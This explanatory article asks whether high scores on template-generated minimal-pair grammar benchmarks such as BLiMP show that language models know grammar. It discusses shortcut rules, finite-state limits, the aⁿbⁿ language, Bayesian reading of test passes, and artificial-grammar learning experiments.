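# Do high scores on generated grammar tests show that language models know grammar?

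## How generated grammar tests work and what a score is taken to show

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to any sequence of words, using patterns it has picked up from a large body of text. Linguists and computer scientists often examine what such programs know about grammar with *minimal pairs*: two nearly identical sentences, one acceptable and one not, that differ in a single grammatical respect. The standard collection for English is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, whose 67,000 pairs all come out of a computer program. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, introduced it with this example:

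- The cats annoy Tim. (acceptable)
- The cats annoys Tim. (unacceptable)

The tester does not ask the model anything. The model simply processes each sentence, and the tester reads off its *string probability*, the probability the model assigns to the whole sentence. Models of this kind work from left to right, so the figure is a product of one factor per word:

P(The cats annoy Tim) = P(The) × P(cats | The) × P(annoy | The cats) × P(Tim | The cats annoy)

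The bar means "given that these words came before". The two sentences share their first two factors, so only the probabilities of the verb and of what follows it can differ. Suppose a model gives *annoy* a chance of 1 in 2,000 after "The cats" and *annoys* a chance of 1 in 20,000, with *Tim* equally likely after either. The acceptable sentence is then ten times as probable, and the model scores a hit. It would also score a hit if the acceptable sentence were only slightly more probable. The score is the number of hits divided by the number of pairs, and guessing gives 50%. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) states the same rule with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

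Because the test scores the whole sentence, words after the error can change the result. Warstadt and colleagues give the example of "The cats are numerous" and "The cats is numerous". *Numerous* is so much more likely after *are* than after *is* that a model could get the pair right without expecting *are* after *cats*. The researchers compared the whole-sentence method with methods that score only the critical word, and found broadly similar results over many pairs, with some differences on particular constructions.

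### From Wikipedia sentences to templates

Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg introduced this way of testing in 2016. According to *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, by Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, the three researchers took sentences from Wikipedia and switched the verb from singular to plural or the reverse. Models at the time did worse as the subject and verb moved farther apart, and worse still when other nouns came between them. Using real sentences is a strength, but the method can only test errors made by changing a verb's ending, which leaves out most of grammar.

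In 2018 Rebecca Marvin and Tal Linzen generated their sentences from small *context-free grammars*. A context-free grammar is a set of rules that can nest phrases inside phrases without limit. If one rule allows a noun phrase to contain a clause, and another puts a noun phrase in each clause, the rules can generate "the cats annoy Tim", then "the cats that the dog chases annoy Tim", then "the cats that the dog that the girls own chases annoy Tim". Each verb comes after any clause nested in its subject, so the verbs appear in the reverse order of their subjects. Marvin and Linzen could therefore make agreement harder by degrees, by placing phrases and clauses between a subject and its verb.

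Nesting matters because a *finite-state device* can handle it only to a limited depth. Such a device has a fixed number of states and no other memory, and linguists call the languages it can recognise *regular*. It can easily check "The cats annoy Tim" because *cats* moves it into a "plural" state that allows *annoy* but not *annoys*. For nested sentences, it needs a separate state for every pattern of singular and plural nouns that still need verbs, so any fixed number of states will be too few for some deeper sentence. Unlimited nesting therefore requires a more powerful machine, but a finite-state device with enough states can handle any finite set of sentences made from templates.

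BLiMP was designed to test much more than agreement. Its sentences come from hand-written *templates*, fixed sequences of slots that a program called the *generator* fills from lists of words. The generator draws on a vocabulary of over 3,000 items, whereas Marvin and Linzen had used fewer than 200.

### One template, step by step

Take the rule that *this* and *that* go with singular nouns. A simplified template for it could work as follows.

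1. Draw a person's name: *Rachelle*.
2. Add the fixed word *had*.
3. Draw the past participle of a verb that takes a thing as its object: *bought*.
4. Draw *this* or *that*: *that*.
5. Draw a countable noun for something a person can buy: *chair*.
6. Print the sentence once with the singular noun and once with the plural.

The result is the pair "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", which Warstadt and colleagues print. Other draws would give "Brett had cleaned this book" against "this books", or "Carlos had sold that unicycle" against "that unicycles". With 40 names, 30 verbs, two determiners and 50 nouns, the template has 120,000 possible pairs, all with the same structure, before the program rules out bad combinations.

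Most of the labour is in step 5. The generator can choose a suitable noun only because people have labelled every word in the vocabulary with its grammatical and semantic features. White and Arase list the kinds of label that BLiMP's templates need: part of speech, inflection, agreement, whether a noun is animate or countable, and what sort of object a verb takes. Some slots need a whole phrase. In the pairs that test *ever*, such as "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over", the generator picks a verb, builds any objects or clauses it requires, and uses the same material in both sentences.

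BLiMP calls each set of 1,000 pairs for one contrast a *paradigm*, and a single rule of English can have several. The rule that a determiner must agree with its noun has eight, because the paradigms differ in three ways: whether the noun or the determiner changes, whether the noun's plural is regular or irregular, and whether an adjective comes between the two words. That rule therefore accounts for 12% of the overall score, while ellipsis, a much larger subject in grammar books, has two paradigms and accounts for 3%.

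### Why researchers generate their tests

Researchers generate test sentences mainly to control length and vocabulary. A long sentence, or one with rare words, gets a low probability whatever its grammar, so a fair comparison must keep both constant. BLiMP's templates produce pairs of sentences that have equal length, counted in vocabulary entries, and differ in at most one entry. Generators also produce odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues answer that both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so any difference in probability still comes from the grammar.

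Researchers also generate tests because published text contains few sentences with exactly one error of a chosen kind, and writing them by hand is slow. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a benchmark for Romanian, has about ten hand-written pairs per construction, compared with a thousand in BLiMP. Its survey of similar tests in other languages shows that methods now vary. The Japanese test takes its pairs from the theoretical literature, the Irish one is entirely hand-made, and the Dutch one combines ten hand-written pairs per paradigm with 90 that researchers generated semi-automatically and then checked. Jumelet and colleagues returned to something like the 2016 method, altering sentences from grammatically annotated corpora, which let them cover 101 languages, but they tested only agreement between subjects and verbs or participles.

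A generator also lets a researcher rerun the whole test with one thing changed. White and Arase rebuilt all 67 BLiMP paradigms three times, with common, rare and very rare words, which would be impractical by hand. A test can have many sentences without much variety. White and Arase counted about 2,600 distinct nouns, verbs and adjectives in the original BLiMP, and the 20 most common make up 14% of all occurrences.

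### BLiMP's results, then and now

To check that English speakers share the intended judgments, Warstadt and colleagues had 20 people judge each of five pairs from every paradigm, about 0.5% of the benchmark. The majority chose the intended sentence in 96.4% of pairs. Individual judges did so 88.6% of the time, and models are usually compared with this lower figure. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) examined the released judgments, which cover 348 pairs, and counted 19 pairs where half the judges or fewer had picked the sentence labelled acceptable.

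Warstadt and colleagues tested four models in the original paper. The weakest was an *n-gram model*, which predicts each word from only the few words before it. Theirs was a 5-gram model, so it used the previous four words. In "The cats that my old neighbour adopted annoy Tim", it would have to predict the verb "annoy" from "my old neighbour adopted", which leaves out "cats". It served as a *baseline*, a deliberately simple system that shows what score is possible without the ability being tested. It scored 61.2%, and Warstadt and colleagues inferred that local word patterns alone probably could not solve BLiMP. Two neural networks trained on Wikipedia text, an LSTM and Transformer-XL, scored just under 70%. The best model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. Its score was 81.5% in an early version of the paper and 83.0% in the revised version.

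The models of 2026 do not score much higher than this. White and Arase tested seven recent open models on the original BLiMP, all of them base models, which have not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The scores range from 78.4% for Google's Gemma-4-31B to 81.9% for Mistral-7B. Qwen2.5-72B, about ninety times the size of the GPT-2 model in the original paper, scores 78.5%. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), Wang, Qiu and colleagues average the log probability over the length of the sentence and find scores between 75% and 80% for six open models. The table compares one of these six, OLMo-3-7B, with the figures from the revised BLiMP paper.

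| Phenomenon (paradigms) | Example: acceptable / unacceptable | 5-gram | GPT-2 | OLMo-3-7B | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement (2) | Many girls insulted themselves / herself | 47.9 | 99.3 | 99 | 97.5 |
| Argument structure (9) | Rose wasn't disturbing / boasting Mark | 71.9 | 81.8 | 73 | 90.0 |
| Binding (7) | Carlos said that Lori helped him / himself | 64.4 | 80.9 | 78 | 87.3 |
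| Control and raising (5) | There was bound / unable to be a fish escaping | 68.5 | 81.9 | 81 | 83.9 |
| Determiner–noun agreement (8) | Rachelle had bought that chair / chairs | 70.0 | 95.8 | 93 | 92.2 |
| Ellipsis (2) | …one important book and Stacey cleans a few / …one book and Stacey cleans a few important | 36.9 | 89.3 | 87 | 85.0 |
| Filler–gap (7) | Brett knew what / that many waiters find | 60.2 | 81.3 | 77 | 86.9 |
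| Irregular forms (2) | Aaron broke / broken the unicycle | 79.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 97.0 |
| Island effects (8) | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2 | 72.7 | 72 | 84.9 |
| Negative polarity items (7) | The truck has clearly / ever tipped over | 45.5 | 76.8 | 72 | 88.1 |
| Quantifiers (4) | No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys | 53.5 | 79.0 | 64 | 86.6 |
| Subject–verb agreement (6) | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla | 60.3 | 86.4 | 88 | 90.9 |

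*Accuracy in per cent.*

The research groups used different code and slightly different scoring, so gaps of a few points between the columns mean little. These differences less easily explain why scores have not risen. Even in the original paper, four sizes of GPT-2, the largest 13 times the smallest, all scored about 84%. Scoring models by their probabilities may be part of the reason, since several of the larger recent models do better when asked directly whether a sentence is acceptable. This form of the test also requires access to those probabilities, so the figures exclude the strongest commercial systems, whose probabilities are not public. For open models, a "high score" on BLiMP means about 80% overall, with scores above 90% on agreement between a determiner and its noun or a reflexive pronoun and its antecedent.

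The method of averaging also affects the score. Some researchers average over the 12 phenomena instead of the 67 paradigms, which gives ellipsis as much weight as argument structure. For GPT-2's results in the table, this raises the average from 83.0% to 84.8%.

### From a score to a claim about knowledge

*Beyond Static and Linear* (2026), a study of how well language models fit human reading times, reports its BLiMP results under the heading "Measuring Grammatical Competence". *Grammatical competence* is knowledge of a language's rules, as distinct from performance on a task. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with "The key to the cabinets are on the table". English speakers often make this mistake because the plural *cabinets* is next to the verb, even though they know that *key* takes *is*. A correct answer doesn't prove competence either, since it can come from something other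 than the rule.

Researchers define competence differently. Jumelet and colleagues adopt a definition of formal linguistic competence that includes both the rules and the "statistical regularities of a language". On that definition, a model that has learned the regularities of English is already partly competent. Someone who counts only the rules would still need to know what produced the score. These definitions explain some, but not all, of the disagreement over BLiMP. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) note the objection that probability mixes grammaticality with likelihood. All 25 of their models score above chance on BLiMP, but Li and Kim treat this as a precondition for looking for grammatical knowledge inside a model, not as proof that the knowledge is there.

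*Construct validity* is psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the papers presenting them offered any evidence of construct validity. Their example is a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its setters pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's success would not predict how it handles larger numbers. They also warn that generated items can be unrepresentative of the task.

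The warning applies to BLiMP, which includes only contrasts that a template could express with two sentences of equal length. Leaving words out usually shortens a sentence, so the ellipsis paradigms cover only special cases within noun phrases. The binding paradigms cover one of the three standard principles that govern what pronouns and names can refer to, because testing the other two requires a way of marking who is meant. A model's score therefore measures its performance only on the part of English grammar that fits this format, and separate evidence is needed to show how far that performance carries over to the rest.

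A model can choose the right answers by using a *shortcut*, a rule that works on the test items but isn't the grammatical rule being tested. Take the filler–gap paradigms, for example. In "Brett knew what many waiters find", *what* serves as the object of *find*, so replacing it with *that* leaves the sentence incomplete. Companion paradigms include an object after the verb, which makes *that* correct and *what* wrong. A speaker who understands how *what* relates to the missing object gets both kinds right. Warstadt and colleagues found that their models more or less succeeded when the object was present and failed when it was missing. Newer models show the same pattern. On the common-word pairs that White and Arase generated, seven recent models average 96.0% with the object present and 24.7% with it missing. Always preferring *that* to *what* would score 100% and 0%. A reader who saw only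 the 96.0% would therefore think that these models follow a grammatical rule that they mostly do not follow.

The BLiMP paper calls its results indirect evidence and cautions against treating a good score as proof of human-like knowledge. It says that conclusions about any one concept require results from several paradigms. It also suggests testing with invented words, which cannot have appeared in a model's training data.

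### A weak test and a gamed test

A shortcut of this kind is a flaw in the test from its release, so it can inflate a model's score even if the model's makers have never heard of the benchmark. GPT-2's training ended before BLiMP existed, so if its score of 83% overstates its knowledge of grammar, the cause is the items or the scoring.

A sound test can stop being a good measure once people aim for a high score, a pattern known as *Goodhart's law* after the economist Charles Goodhart. For example, if a health ministry judges hospitals by how long patients wait after coming through the door, managers can improve the figure by keeping patients in ambulances outside. BLiMP's generation scripts are public, so a developer could use them to produce a million sentences from the same templates and train a model on those. The score would probably go up, but nobody could tell from it whether the model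 had learned anything about English outside the templates.

Weak tests and gamed tests call for different evidence and different repairs, though discussions of benchmarks often confuse the two. A researcher can check whether a test is weak by giving it to a system that plainly lacks the ability, or by reading through the items for giveaways. Better items can fix a weak test. Gaming shows up as a gap between scores on the familiar test and scores on a new one of the same kind, and better items will not help for long if developers train on those too. The problems can also compound, because a test with an easy shortcut takes less effort to game.

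There is little sign so far that the makers of large general-purpose models have tried to raise their BLiMP scores. If they had, scores would probably have risen since 2019, but they have stayed near 80%. For these models, the more pressing concern is whether the test was weak to begin with.

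## What a finite-state test can and cannot tell apart

A grammar test is weak if a system that lacks the grammar can pass it. Such a system always exists for tests made from templates, because a template can produce only a finite number of sentences. The same limit applies to BLiMP's 67 paradigms taken together, and to any context-free grammar in which no phrase can contain another phrase of the same kind, because its rules can apply only a limited number of times. A recursive grammar can generate infinitely many sentences, but any test file made from it is still finite.

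A finite-state device can handle any finite set of sentences by storing it as a list. One state stands for "The", another for "The cats", another for "The cats annoy", and so on for every opening in the list. If BLiMP's 67,000 acceptable sentences had eight words each, about 536,000 states would be enough to accept all of them and reject their unacceptable partners. A device for a single template can be far smaller. To choose "Rachelle had bought that chair" over "Rachelle had bought that chairs", it only has to enter a "singular" state after *this* or *that* and then accept only a singular noun. Even an n-gram model could distinguish all the pairs if its window were longer than the longest test sentence and its table contained the right entries. The 5-gram baseline's score of 61.2% on BLiMP reflects its four words of context and its training text, not a limit on finite-state devices in general.

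A system with no general ability to nest phrases could still get a perfect score on a template test, though this doesn't mean that any language model works from a list. Evidence for that ability has to come from the choice of test sentences, or from reasons to think that other explanations of the score are unlikely.

### Counting a's and b's

Theorists study nesting with an artificial language whose only words are *a* and *b*. Its sentences have the form aⁿbⁿ, which means some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. Two rules generate all of them. One replaces the symbol S with ab, and the other replaces S with aSb, which puts an a and a b around whatever replaces the inner S.

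Suppose a test contains only strings in which n is 1, 2 or 3. The machine below gets every one right. States A0 to A3 record how many a's it has read, and states B2 to B0 record how many b's must still follow.

| State | Input so far | If the next letter is a | If the next letter is b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 (start) | nothing | A1 | reject |
| A1 | a | A2 | B0 |
| A2 | aa | A3 | B1 |
| A3 | aaa | reject | B2 |
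| B2 | aaab | reject | B1 |
| B1 | aab, aaabb | reject | B0 |
| B0 (accept) | ab, aabb, aaabbb | reject | reject |

For a test that goes up to n = k, the machine needs 2k + 2 states: k + 1 to count the a's, k to count the b's still due, and a reject state that it never leaves. It makes no errors up to n = k but fails at n = k + 1. The machine in the table rejects aaaabbbb as soon as the fourth a arrives. Adding two states would fix this but move the failure to n = 5.

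Adding more states cannot eliminate the failure. Suppose a machine has m states and is tested separately on strings of one a, two a's, and so on up to m + 1 a's. There are more strings than states, so at least two of them, with i and j a's, must leave the machine in the same state. It must then either accept both i a's followed by i b's and j a's followed by i b's, or reject both, although only the first string belongs to the language.

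Much cruder machines can pass some tests. *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory* (Fitch and Friederici, 2012) reviews experiments that taught aⁿbⁿ to people, monkeys and birds. If the correct strings all have n = 2 or n = 3, a learner can pass by storing those two patterns, and only a string with n = 4 will reveal this. If the incorrect strings are all of the kind abab or baab, a learner can pass by accepting any run of a's followed by any run of b's. To rule this out, the test needs unequal strings such as aaabb, which several published experiments left out. A team working with zebra finches pointed out that each bird may use a different crude rule, and the pooled results can then look like knowledge of the grammar when no single bird has it. An average over BLiMP's paradigms could mislead in the same way if a model took a different shortcut in each.

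*MLRegTest* (2023), a benchmark for machine learning of regular languages, includes two safeguards. Some of its test sets contain strings longer than any in training, and some pair a correct string with an incorrect one that differs by a single edit.

A learner can also end up somewhere between memorizing a list of strings and learning the rule. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) retested a neural network that McCoy and Griffiths had trained on thousands of small artificial languages so that it would learn new ones quickly. After 1,000 example strings of aⁿbⁿ, none with n above 16, the network had a perfect score on the original measure, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings. The paper then checked, for every n up to 1,000, whether the network predicted the end of the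 string at the right point and nowhere else. It did so up to n = 38 and failed at every n after that. With 100,000 examples, the limit rose only to 45.

The network had done more than store its examples, since 38 is over twice the longest n it had seen. But it had not learned to count, although networks of its type can represent an exact counter. A randomly generated test would hardly ever have revealed the problem, because the generator for this language stops with probability 1/3 at each step and so produces a string with n above 38 about once in five million draws.

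### Why failure tells more than success

A wrong answer at n = 39 shows that the network does not follow the rule for every n. But no number of right answers could have shown that it does, because some machine gives the same right answers and then a wrong one later. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about learning from examples. Suppose two infinite languages have only a finite set of strings in common, and a learner sees exactly those strings. Any new string it produces will be missing from at least one of the languages, so the learner cannot be sure that the string is correct.

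Psychologists face the same difficulty with people. Researchers concluded from a 2001 experiment that their participants had learned hierarchical structure. *You Can't Get There from Here* re-examines that experiment. In its simulations, a simple heuristic learner passed the same tests and matched the human results better than the alternatives did.

Passing a finite test can establish which language a system recognises only if there is a known limit on how complicated the system might be. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, show that if a finite-state device has at most n states, its answers on all strings up to length 2n − 2 determine which language it recognises. For ten states and a two-letter alphabet, that means testing all 524,287 strings up to length 18. For context-free grammars, a sufficient length exists for every grammar size, but Chen and colleagues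 prove that no program can calculate an upper bound on that length from the size. A language model is a finite machine too, but nobody has a useful limit on its number of states, and a test of 1,000 English sentences is far from exhaustive.

A system that knows a rule can still give wrong answers. A person who understands aⁿbⁿ may lose count at 40, just as English speakers who know that *key* takes *is* sometimes say "the key to the cabinets are". A wrong answer shows that a system doesn't apply the rule reliably, but testers can conclude that it lacks the rule only if they can rule out slips of memory or attention.

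### Is English beyond finite-state devices?

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that English has the same kind of nesting as aⁿbⁿ. He set out the argument in a 1956 technical paper, *Three Models for the Description of Language*, and his short book *Syntactic Structures* made the claim famous a year later. The paper starts from three frames, in which each S stands for a whole sentence: "If S1, then S2", "Either S3, or S4", and "The man who said that S5, is arriving today". In these frames, *if* goes with *then*, *either* with *or*, and *man* with *is*. Since any S can be another sentence of the same sort, a speaker can put one frame inside another: "If either the man who said that Tim left is arriving today or Kayla is lying, then Brett is wrong." The words that complete the pairs come in the reverse order of the words that open them, with *is* before *or* and *or* before *then*. If speakers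 can repeat this nesting without limit, no fixed number of states will be enough.

*Syntactic Structures* is often credited with proving that English is not a regular language. Pullum (2011) argues in *On the mathematical foundations of Syntactic Structures* that the book only asserts this conclusion and that the 1956 paper does not complete the argument either. The argument treats *if* and *then* as a required pair, but *if* can appear without *then*, as in "If it rains, we leave." Also, a regular language can contain a part that is not regular. For example, the language "any number of a's followed by any number of b's" is regular, but it contains the non-regular set of all strings aⁿbⁿ. Finding a non-regular part inside English therefore does not prove that English as a whole is non-regular.

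A standard argument shows that no finite-state device can recognise English. It starts with the set of strings that consist of "The man", then any number of repetitions of "that the woman", then any number of repetitions of "knew", then "slept". A finite-state device can recognise this set. The only English sentences in it are those with equal numbers of the two repeated parts, such as "The man that the woman knew slept" and "The man that the woman that the woman knew knew slept". If a finite-state device could recognise English, running it alongside the first device would give a larger finite-state device that accepts exactly these sentences. But they follow the pattern aⁿbⁿ, with "that the woman" as a and "knew" as b, and no finite-state device can recognise that pattern.

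The repaired proof still depends on the premise that English allows such sentences at every depth, but people struggle with them after only a few levels. Gross (1995) gives the example "The cake that the rat that the cat killed ate was stale" and holds that embedding has to stop at depth three at most for people to understand the sentence. Kornai goes further and defends Reich's 1969 view that natural languages are finite-state.

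Chomsky anticipated this reply. He conceded that a finite-state grammar becomes possible if depth has an upper limit, since a list of sentences is itself a finite-state grammar, but he said it would be too complicated to be useful. *Finite-State Parsing of Phrase-Structure Languages and the Status of Readjustment Rules* supports the concession by describing Chomsky's procedure for building a finite-state device that handles centre-embedding, the nesting of a phrase in the middle of another, up to any chosen depth.

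The number of states needed to track agreement grows quickly with the number of subjects still waiting for a verb. A device with one state for every pattern of singular and plural subjects needs 2,047 states to handle up to ten of them. A device with a memory that holds ten items can do the same with one rule, "match each verb to the most recent subject still waiting". This second device is also finite-state, because a limited memory has a limited number of conditions. Fitch and Friederici recommend models of this type for people, because the models, like people, can handle distance between related words but fail when there are too many levels of embedding.

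The label "finite-state" does not distinguish knowing a rule from cheating with a memorized list. A machine with the rule and a small memory can handle new words and combinations at the depths it can manage, unlike a list. If a language model handles sentences as deeply nested as people can handle and fails only on deeper ones, its failure on a five-level sentence is poor evidence that it lacks English grammar.

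### When a list is a poor explanation

A lookup table can explain any score on a finite test, but the explanation is often implausible. GPT-2 is older than BLiMP, so it could not have stored sentences from the benchmark. A table of general word sequences is implausible because of its size. Fitch and Friederici illustrate this with the psychologist Willem Levelt's calculation for a sentence that begins "The woman you recently invited" and ends "seems to be sick". Fifteen words separate *woman* from *seems*. If each of those words had only four possibilities, the table would need 4¹⁵ entries, more than a billion, which is far too many for a child to learn one by one. A billion parameters is not many for a language model today, but with BLiMP's 3,000 vocabulary items, the table would need about 10⁵² entries, which no model could hold.

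Levelt's calculation is evidence against tables of word sequences, but Fitch and Friederici wrongly use it against finite-state grammars in general. A finite-state device can keep a single "singular" state across any number of words. Compact shortcuts of this kind are the serious alternatives to a grammatical rule.

Some people can generalise a nested pattern to deeper levels than they were taught. In *Infinite use of finite means?*, McCoy, Culbertson and colleagues (2021) taught 103 adults an invented language in which each opening word had its own closing partner, such as *klo* for *gri*, and the partners closed in reverse order. The training sequences had at most two levels of embedding. To make incorrect test sequences at the deeper levels, the researchers swapped two words in the second half, which kept the same words and left every neighbouring pair legal. Thirty participants reached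 75% at the deepest level they had practised. They then accepted 87% of the correct sequences with three levels, which they had never seen. A learner who had concluded that the language stops at two levels would have accepted none of these.

A test with three levels of embedding goes only one level deeper than a test with two. In *Patterns and factors in natural systems*, Stabler (2012) asks about such evidence why we should not suppose that the boundary is blurred, with three embeddings marginal and ten excluded.

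McCoy and colleagues asked whether each sequence was possible, instead of which of two was better, because someone who thinks that all three-level sequences are impossible may still find the scrambled one worse. Minimal-pair tests only compare two sentences, so when a model gives the better of two deeply nested sentences a higher probability, this doesn't show that it treats that sentence as English.

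Even successful generalisation does not show which mechanism produced it. The textbook device for centre-embedding is a stack, a memory that returns the latest item first. In *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025) found that adults who had to produce such sequences generalised beyond the trained depth but showed no sign of using a stack. The adults' errors and the pauses between their responses fitted a queue, which a person has to search from the beginning each time to find the next item needed. Accuracy scores alone could not have distinguished a stack from a queue.

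### Three rules for choosing a verb

Deep nesting is rare, and most agreement tests do not depend on it. In practice, it matters more whether their sentences distinguish the English rule from simple alternatives. A model might match the verb to the nearest noun before it, to the first noun in the sentence, or to the head of the subject, which is the noun that the rest of the subject describes. English uses the head. The example sentences here are illustrations, and the correct verb in each is *sleep*, not *sleeps*.

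| Sentence type | Example | Nearest noun | First noun | Head of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The cats sleep | right | right | right |
| Phrase after the head | The cats near the tree sleep | wrong | right | right |
| Phrase before the subject | In the garden the cats sleep | right | wrong | right |
| Phrases in both places | In the garden the cats near the tree sleep | wrong | wrong | right |

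All three rules score 100% on simple sentences, and adding more pairs like "The cats sleep" would not change that. On a test that mixes simple sentences with sentences that have a phrase after the head, the nearest-noun rule drops to 50%, but the first-noun rule still scores 100%. The only sentences on which both shortcuts fail are those with phrases both before and after the head. On a test with equal numbers of all four types, each shortcut scores 50%.

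Choosing singular or plural at random for each noun would weaken this design. In the table, *garden* and *tree* are singular while *cats* is plural. If the generator instead made every noun singular or plural with equal probability, the misleading noun would match the head half the time, and the shortcut would then give the right verb. Each shortcut's score over the four types would rise from 50% to 75%.

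The table distinguishes the head rule from two other rules, but not from every alternative. For example, a model could match the verb to the first noun outside any phrase that begins with a preposition such as *in* or *near*. That rule gets all four types right but fails on "That the cats sleep annoys Tim", where the subject is a whole clause and takes a singular verb. A tester who had not thought of this shortcut would have no reason to include that sentence.

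### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, puts a number on these comparisons:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(pass | rule) / P(pass | shortcut)

The prior odds are how likely the model is, before the test, to have the rule compared with the shortcut. The fraction is the probability that a model with the rule would pass, divided by the probability that a model with the shortcut would. As an invented example, suppose a model with the rule passes with probability 0.95 and the prior odds are even.

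- If the shortcut passes with probability 0.90, the fraction is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. A pass raises the probability of the rule from 50% to 51%.
- If the shortcut passes with probability 0.05, the fraction is 0.95/0.05, or 19. A pass raises the probability of the rule from 50% to 95%.

The model's score could be identical in both cases. The difference comes from the shortcut's chance of passing, which a score table leaves out. Researchers can estimate it by running shortcuts on the test, as some have done for BLiMP. On the easier test, a failure is more informative than a pass. The chance of failing is 0.05 for a model that uses the rule and 0.10 for one that uses the shortcut, so a failure halves the odds of the rule, whereas a pass raises them by only 6%.

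A model that had memorized the exact test items would pass as surely as one that had learned the rule, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass doesn't change the odds between the two explanations. Any case against memorization must then rest on the prior odds, for example because the list would be very long or because the model was trained before the items were written. Testing the model on new sentences can also help, because a model that had only memorized the list would have to guess.

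### Why 1,000 items are not 1,000 tests

Pairs in a paradigm that come from one template are not independent pieces of evidence, so their fractions should not be multiplied together. A model that gets "Rachelle had bought that chair" right will probably get "Brett had cleaned this book" right for the same reason, whatever that reason is. Suppose the probabilities 0.95 and 0.90 apply to single pairs and a model gets 1,000 pairs right. Raising 0.95/0.90 to the 1,000th power gives odds of about 10²³ to 1 in favour of the rule, which is absurd if all the pairs come from one template that barely separates the two explanations.

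Survey statisticians have a formula for samples whose members resemble one another:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of items, and r is the correlation between the results on two items from the same template. The effective sample size, n_eff, is the number of independent items that would carry as much information. It equals n when r is 0 and falls to 1 when r is 1.

If r were 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, the formula would give 1,000 items an effective size of 1,000/100.9, or about 10. A million items from the same template would still give about 10, because the effective size can never exceed 1/r. With ten effective items, the odds of 10²³ to 1 would shrink to roughly 1.7 to 1. The standard error of an 80% score would rise from 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 independent items to nearly 13 points with ten.

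This correction applies when a paradigm's score is used to estimate how well a model handles a rule of English, because the template is then one sample of the sentences the rule covers. If the score is used only to estimate how often the model gets this template right, 1,000 random draws count as 1,000 observations, and the estimate is as precise as it looks.

Adding templates raises the effective size even when adding items to existing templates does not. Twenty unrelated templates with 50 items each also total 1,000 items, but at the same r their effective size is about 170. For BLiMP's 67 paradigms, which total 67,000 items, the effective size would be about 660. In practice it would be lower, because eight of the paradigms test the same rule about determiners and nouns.

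## Experiments with artificial languages whose grammar is known

Nobody has written a complete grammar of English, so a researcher who doubts a model's score on an English test has no exact standard to check it against. With an artificial language, the experimenter writes the grammar first, generates strings of letters from it, and controls everything the learner sees during training. The experimenter can then tell whether any string is grammatical, including strings the learner has never seen. If a learner scores well, the experimenter can use further strings to test whether it has learned the grammar or only a simpler rule that fitted the test. Psychologists began running such experiments on people in the 1960s and soon disagreed about what a good score meant.

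### Reber's letter strings

In *Implicit Learning of Artificial Grammars* (1967), Arthur Reber asked people to memorise strings of the letters P, S, T, V and X without telling them that a finite-state grammar had produced the strings. He then told them that the strings followed rules and asked them to judge whether new strings followed the same rules. They were right about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, although they could say little about the rules. Reber concluded that they had learned the grammar without trying to, and called this implicit learning.

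Researchers later trained neural networks on languages based on Reber's grammar, as *MLRegTest* recounts. One common version has five states and an end point.

| State | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | T, go to 1 | P, go to 2 |
| 1 | S, stay in 1 | X, go to 3 |
| 2 | T, stay in 2 | V, go to 4 |
| 3 | X, go to 2 | S, end |
| 4 | P, go to 3 | V, end |

A string is grammatical if its letters lead from the start to the end. TSXXVV is grammatical because it passes through states 1, 1, 3, 2 and 4 and then ends. TSXTVV is ungrammatical because its first three letters lead to state 3, which does not allow a T.

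Someone could do well on these strings without knowing anything about states. Only 16 of the 25 possible pairs of neighbouring letters occur in grammatical strings. Suppose a person accepts any string that begins with T or P, ends with S or V, and contains only those 16 pairs. Among six-letter strings, this person would accept all seven grammatical ones and 317 (2%) of the 15,618 ungrammatical ones. They would therefore score 99% on a test with equal numbers of grammatical strings and randomly chosen ungrammatical ones.

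Even with the same grammar and learner, the score depends heavily on how the tester makes the wrong strings. There are 168 ways to change one letter in one of the seven right strings, and every change produces a wrong string. The pair rule accepts 46 of these, or 27%, so the score on a balanced test falls to 86%. If the tester used only those 46 as wrong strings, the score would be 50%.

### Fragments instead of rules

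In *Synthetic Grammar Learning* (1990), Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau tested the fragment explanation on people. One group studied whole strings, while another studied only the letter pairs in them. The second group could not have learned the grammar's states, but it classified new strings almost as well as the first. Participants were also good at rejecting strings with an illegal pair but much worse at rejecting strings with legal pairs in the wrong places.

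Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire (1996) tried to separate the two kinds of knowledge. They measured how often the two- and three-letter fragments of each test string had appeared in training, then chose test strings so that right and wrong ones were equally familiar by this measure. Participants still classified the strings better than chance, but they also tended to accept strings with familiar fragments, whether or not the strings were right. Knowledge of fragments therefore explains much, though perhaps not all, of Reber's result. Fragments are also hard to balance completely, because a wrong string can contain familiar fragments in positions where they never occurred in training.

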